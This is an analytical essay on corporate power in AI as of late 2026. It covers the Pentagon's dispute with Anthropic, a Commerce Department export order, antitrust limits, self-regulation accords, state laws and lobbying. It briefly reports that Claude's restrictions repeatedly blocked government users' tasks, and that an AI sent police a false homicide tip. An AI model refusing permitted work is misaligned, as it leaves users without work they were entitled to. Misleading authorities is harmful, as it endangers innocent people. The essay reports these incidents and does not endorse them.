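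His deadline has not passed, but by December 2026 Washington had mostly gone in another direction. The federal government has become a shareholder in around forty companies (Herbst 2026, *Fourteen to One*), including Intel, but it runs none of the frontier AI companies. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest initial share sale on record. Even the Pentagon's dispute with the company did not end in a takeover.

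In September, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that was supposed to make their work safer. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and made no public authority responsible for receiving reports or imposing penalties. The government does not seem to be preparing to take control, but this is weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency, since no company has yet come close to threatening it.

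### Can anyone stay ahead?

Cotra's argument depends on one company pulling away from its rivals, but public evidence from November 2026 shows that the leading companies stayed close. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It scored 174 on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability, beating OpenAI's record of 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Anthropic's lead equaled a little over four months of progress. Eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

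However, a close race could still become unstable if it speeds up, as this one has. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment published in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes a post by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because of its growing ability to build its successors.

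If progress doubles in speed, a four-month lead is worth eight months of progress at the old rate. That is a commercial advantage, but nowhere near enough to defeat an army. Amodei also says the speed-up is happening across the industry, which would tend to help rivals keep up. For one company to leave the rest behind, its progress would have to accelerate much further before competitors could copy its methods or hire the people who knew them.

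The tie is also only between released models. Outsiders can't compare the systems that companies keep for their own research, which matter most to Cotra's argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason may well be sincere, but the redaction leaves the public unable to judge how large a private lead has become.

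### Rules for the leading company

Cotra sees two problems with trying to keep several companies evenly matched. A tighter race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe, and nobody knows how to keep them even. She prefers two rules. A company would have to let anyone buy any model it uses internally, and it would have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that training.

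The first rule would end secret leads, but it would not make customers the company's equals. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that a developer could sell its AI widely and still capture almost all the economic benefit. It could also run far more copies than any customer could afford. Some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone, for example if they make it easy to design biological weapons. For such cases, 80,000 Hours suggests giving access to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Davidson and colleagues add that governments should buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier, which would reduce the dependence that Cotra fears.

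Cotra's second rule addresses the problem more directly, because an AI workforce that refused illegal orders would provide some of the restraint that reluctant soldiers and employees provide now. It would help restrain a president as well as a chief executive, at least until the president changed the law. Both rules require outside inspectors, as Cotra says, and the inspectors would need to see the training process as well as the finished product. METR's access to Anthropic suggests that this is possible, but a company can withdraw voluntary access.

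Open-weight models are another useful protection against dependence on one company. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and nobody can cut off the supply. They offer less protection against a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because the best open models are some months behind the leading ones, and running millions of copies still requires data centers. Also, nobody can recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous.

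Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, would rather make attacks harder for everyone. His 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* proposed "d/acc", speeding up technologies that favor defense and do not rely on a central authority, such as secure software and better protection against disease. With these technologies, a defender may not need AI as good as the attacker's. If a mathematical proof shows that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw, even a more skilled hacker cannot exploit that flaw. But the army's computers would need such protection before the company pulled ahead, and replacing old government software usually takes years. Secure software also would not stop a company from gaining power by winning over the president.

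### Checks inside the company

A company's own directors could in principle stop its leader much sooner than a government could. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. The board had clear legal authority to do so, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

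OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 kept the nonprofit formally in charge. The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit's stake was about 26% at the time, slightly less than Microsoft's. Appointing directors is a real power, but the 2023 board had similar powers and could not enforce its decision to fire Sam Altman.

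Anthropic set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Money could also be an obstacle if the trustees ordered an expensive halt, because the staff would have to give up part of their wealth. Herbst cites a calculation that Anthropic's founders and employees, about 5,300 people, held shares worth $433 billion at the end of the first day of trading.

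The 2023 OpenAI crisis also suggests that automation could either strengthen or weaken a board's control over a chief executive. Employees were the decisive check on power in that crisis, and they used it to restore the chief executive. If AI replaced most of them, a board might find it easier to remove a leader because it wouldn't have to fear a mass resignation. But if the AI obeyed the leader, the board's vote might have no effect. Forethought warns in its note that a chief executive with AGI could start ignoring the directors and the largest shareholders.

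## How well have governments controlled AI companies so far?

The most open fight so far between a government and a frontier AI company began with a July 2025 contract, in which the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms banned the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

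### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created with hostile foreign suppliers in mind. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

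Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The contract itself mattered much less, since it was worth at most $100 million a year, which Anthropic now takes in about every 13 hours.

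The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on August 27. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic's chief executive the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, saying of the contract talks that "we are very close here". The official probably would not have written that if he or she had really expected sabotage.

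The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked government users' tasks (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of the company's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*,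 2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Clearinghouse's record of the litigation, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

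The courts therefore limited how far the government could punish a supplier, but did not require it to keep using one. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. Her critics still think she went too far. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

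Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it could do without the Pentagon's business, and the Pentagon could retaliate because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by September. The Pentagon would have found it much harder to replace a company with the only adequate model.

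The administration seems to have noticed this risk. Constantin reports that a memo President Trump issued in June requires vendors to get the government's approval before they switch off, weaken or change any model that troops rely on. Anthropic, however, had no such power. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, or even see what the military asked it. Anthropic could still decline to supply the next model, and falling a year behind would be a serious loss for an army when AI is improving this quickly.

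### The June export order

A less famous episode better shows what the US government can do to an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so that night.

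Anthropic shut down access to its Mythos model after a US order that Bloomberg called unprecedented (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The government had not published the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*), so outsiders could not check its legal basis. The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

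China's rapid action against Ant Group left open whether a government with independent courts could move as fast. In June, the US government took less than a day to stop Anthropic from selling its best products to anyone, using a letter ordering it to do so. The earlier Pentagon dispute had concerned only what Anthropic would sell to one customer. To defy the order, Anthropic would have had to keep the models running, but it complied at once.

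Other countries had no such control. Constantin notes that developers in India lost the models overnight. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could one day stage the equivalent of a national strike against a country by withholding services it relies on. India experienced a mild version of this, although the American government made the decision. Most countries may have less to fear from an AI company acting alone than from one acting together with the United States.

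### What antitrust law can reach

Both confrontations involved national security powers, which presidents can use quickly and sometimes abuse. Antitrust law, the ordinary tool against private economic power, is slower and more demanding.

Being a monopoly is legal in the United States. To win a monopolization case under the Sherman Act, the government must define a market and show that the company has monopoly power in it, which usually means a share of well over half. It must also prove that the company gained or kept this power by shutting out rivals, for instance through exclusive contracts, and not simply by having a better product.

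Mergers are easier to stop. The Clayton Act forbids a merger whose effect may be to reduce competition substantially, so the government only has to show that the merger is likely to harm competition. Companies must also report large mergers in advance and wait, which gives officials time to sue before the deal closes. In December 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's planned $40 billion purchase of Arm, which designs processors, and Nvidia gave up about two months later. But companies have found ways around these rules. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid about $650 million, largely to license its technology, without buying the company.

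Antitrust law is hardest to apply to a lead that a company builds in its own laboratory. Suppose a company's AI improves its own successors until nobody else can compete. The company has bought no rival and signed no exclusive deal that regulators could challenge. If it keeps its best model for internal use, that model has no market share to measure. American courts also rarely require a company to share its advantages with competitors, so Cotra's proposal to make companies sell any model they use internally would almost certainly need a new law.

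Recent cases against technology companies show how slow monopolization suits can be:

- **Google, search.** The Justice Department sued in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and chose the remedies in September 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed.
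- **Google, advertising.** In April 2025 another federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for the software that places ads on websites, in a suit filed in January 2023. The government then asked her to order the sale of Google's ad exchange.
- **Meta.** The FTC sued in December 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, because the judge found that it faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube and had no monopoly at that point. The FTC appealed.

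The search case took almost five years to reach a remedy, slightly longer than the Standard Oil case took from lawsuit to final judgment. ChatGPT did not exist when the case began, and by the end Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed its course. He extended the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini assistant, so the case may do more to keep AI markets open than it did for search. But METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which makes five years seem very long. If one company pulled far ahead of its rivals, the market might no longer exist by the time a judge ruled on it.

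Regulators can act faster in narrower disputes. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In the United States, FTC staff published a study in January 2025 of the partnerships that tied OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The FTC's current investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which CBS News reported in October 2026, concerns consumer protection rather than market power. It could force the companies to change how they treat their customers.

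### Will the market concentrate anyway?

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) why the AI industry might move toward monopoly even if every company competes fairly. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. For example, if two companies each spend $10 billion a year on training and $50 a year serving each customer, a company with 100 million customers spends $150 per customer, while one with 500 million spends $70. The larger company could charge $100, make a profit of $30 per customer and bankrupt the smaller one.

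One general model can also do many jobs, so a company that leads in one line of business can enter others cheaply. Korinek and Vipra worry that one company could come to dominate the market. They also worry about companies that control several stages of production. For example, a cloud provider that also builds models could favor its own. But they describe fierce competition among the leading developers as well. Competition was still strong in November 2026. Models go out of date quickly, so a leader has to keep paying to train new ones, and each generation gives rivals another chance to catch up.

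Carvalho thinks governments could help one or two AI companies absorb much of the wider economy. In his scenario, which he presents as an unlikely extreme, officials who want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The scenario also depends on the leading models being expensive and hard to copy. He calls competition policy a critical tool for preventing it.

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, argued in a 2023 *New York Times* essay that existing rules already covered AI and that her agency could enforce them. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose going beyond lawsuits by drawing on older rules that governed railroads, banks and telephone networks. Under such rules, governments could stop a cloud company from owning a model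 developer, for example, or require it to serve all customers on equal terms.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Antitrust enforcement can deal with much of what Korinek and Vipra fear from companies that own several stages of production, because courts can forbid the deals and discrimination that cause the harm. It can do little about advantages from falling average costs or a secret lead. The rules that Narechania and Sitaraman describe are more promising for those problems, since they would apply before anyone had proved misconduct. But Congress would have to pass most of them, and AI companies are spending heavily to influence Congress.

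### Voluntary promises and binding laws

The federal government has largely left AI companies to regulate themselves, as it probably would if they had captured it. On September 29, 2026, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that left audits to their own boards. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They will not be fined if they miss that deadline.

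VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, write that Trump has no interest in new regulations and has endorsed a system in which the companies police themselves. But they also describe a reversal within weeks, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The White House declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was "not optional", though it had no new statute to back that demand.

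Several US states have laws regulating AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report such incidents. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

New York's RAISE Act sets tiny penalties. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue. Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million, but after heavy lobbying by the industry, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast,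 allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its latest pace.

The state laws may still have more effect than their fines suggest. Employees, journalists and shareholders can hold a company to its published safety plan, and a misleading plan could be expensive for a company that now sells shares to the public. Many technology companies thought state AI laws were worth fighting and wanted a moratorium on them, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

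### Money in the 2026 elections

Direct lobbying by AI developers is still fairly small. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent more than $26 million. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It favors light regulation, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By February 2026, Meta had set aside $65 million for state races, and Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules.

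These early commitments total $210 million, little more than Anthropic's revenue in a day. Companies this size could spend many times as much with little effect on their finances, so the amounts spent in 2026 are a poor guide to what they could spend on a race they badly wanted to win.

The AI industry's campaign spending achieved less than its donors hoped. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, judged in November 2026 that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and that pro-safety groups had done well. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result doesn't show whether the public supports regulation. A frontier AI company, Anthropic, also paid for part of the pro-safety campaign.

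A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that leave it a lot of freedom, as Anthropic's lobbying suggests. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

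By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals, according to Transformer: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model. None has become law. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

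This record fits partial capture better than complete capture. The industry has held off binding federal rules and weakened at least one state law, but it has failed to stop states from legislating and has lost elections it paid to influence. Washington has also treated one of the largest AI companies very harshly, but a government can do that and still let the industry as a whole write its own rules. The harsh treatment is not good evidence that Washington is independent of the industry, because Lin found that officials were punishing the company for its opinions.

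The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that AI companies already have too much influence over work, public money and public services, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. Its co-directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, criticized government support for the industry's expansion in an op-ed with the historian Susannah Glickman. They argue that talk of a race with China makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic, and that promoting national monopolies does not reliably make a country more competitive or create lasting jobs.

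The events of 2026 give this view some support. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the government a 5% stake in his company. The companies chose these percentages themselves, though both offers are generous by ordinary standards. The Pentagon dispute fits less well, because the government used national security as an argument against a company and seriously harmed it. But AI Now is concerned with how much a company can get while obeying every law, and testing whether the state could stop the company in a fight doesn't measure that.
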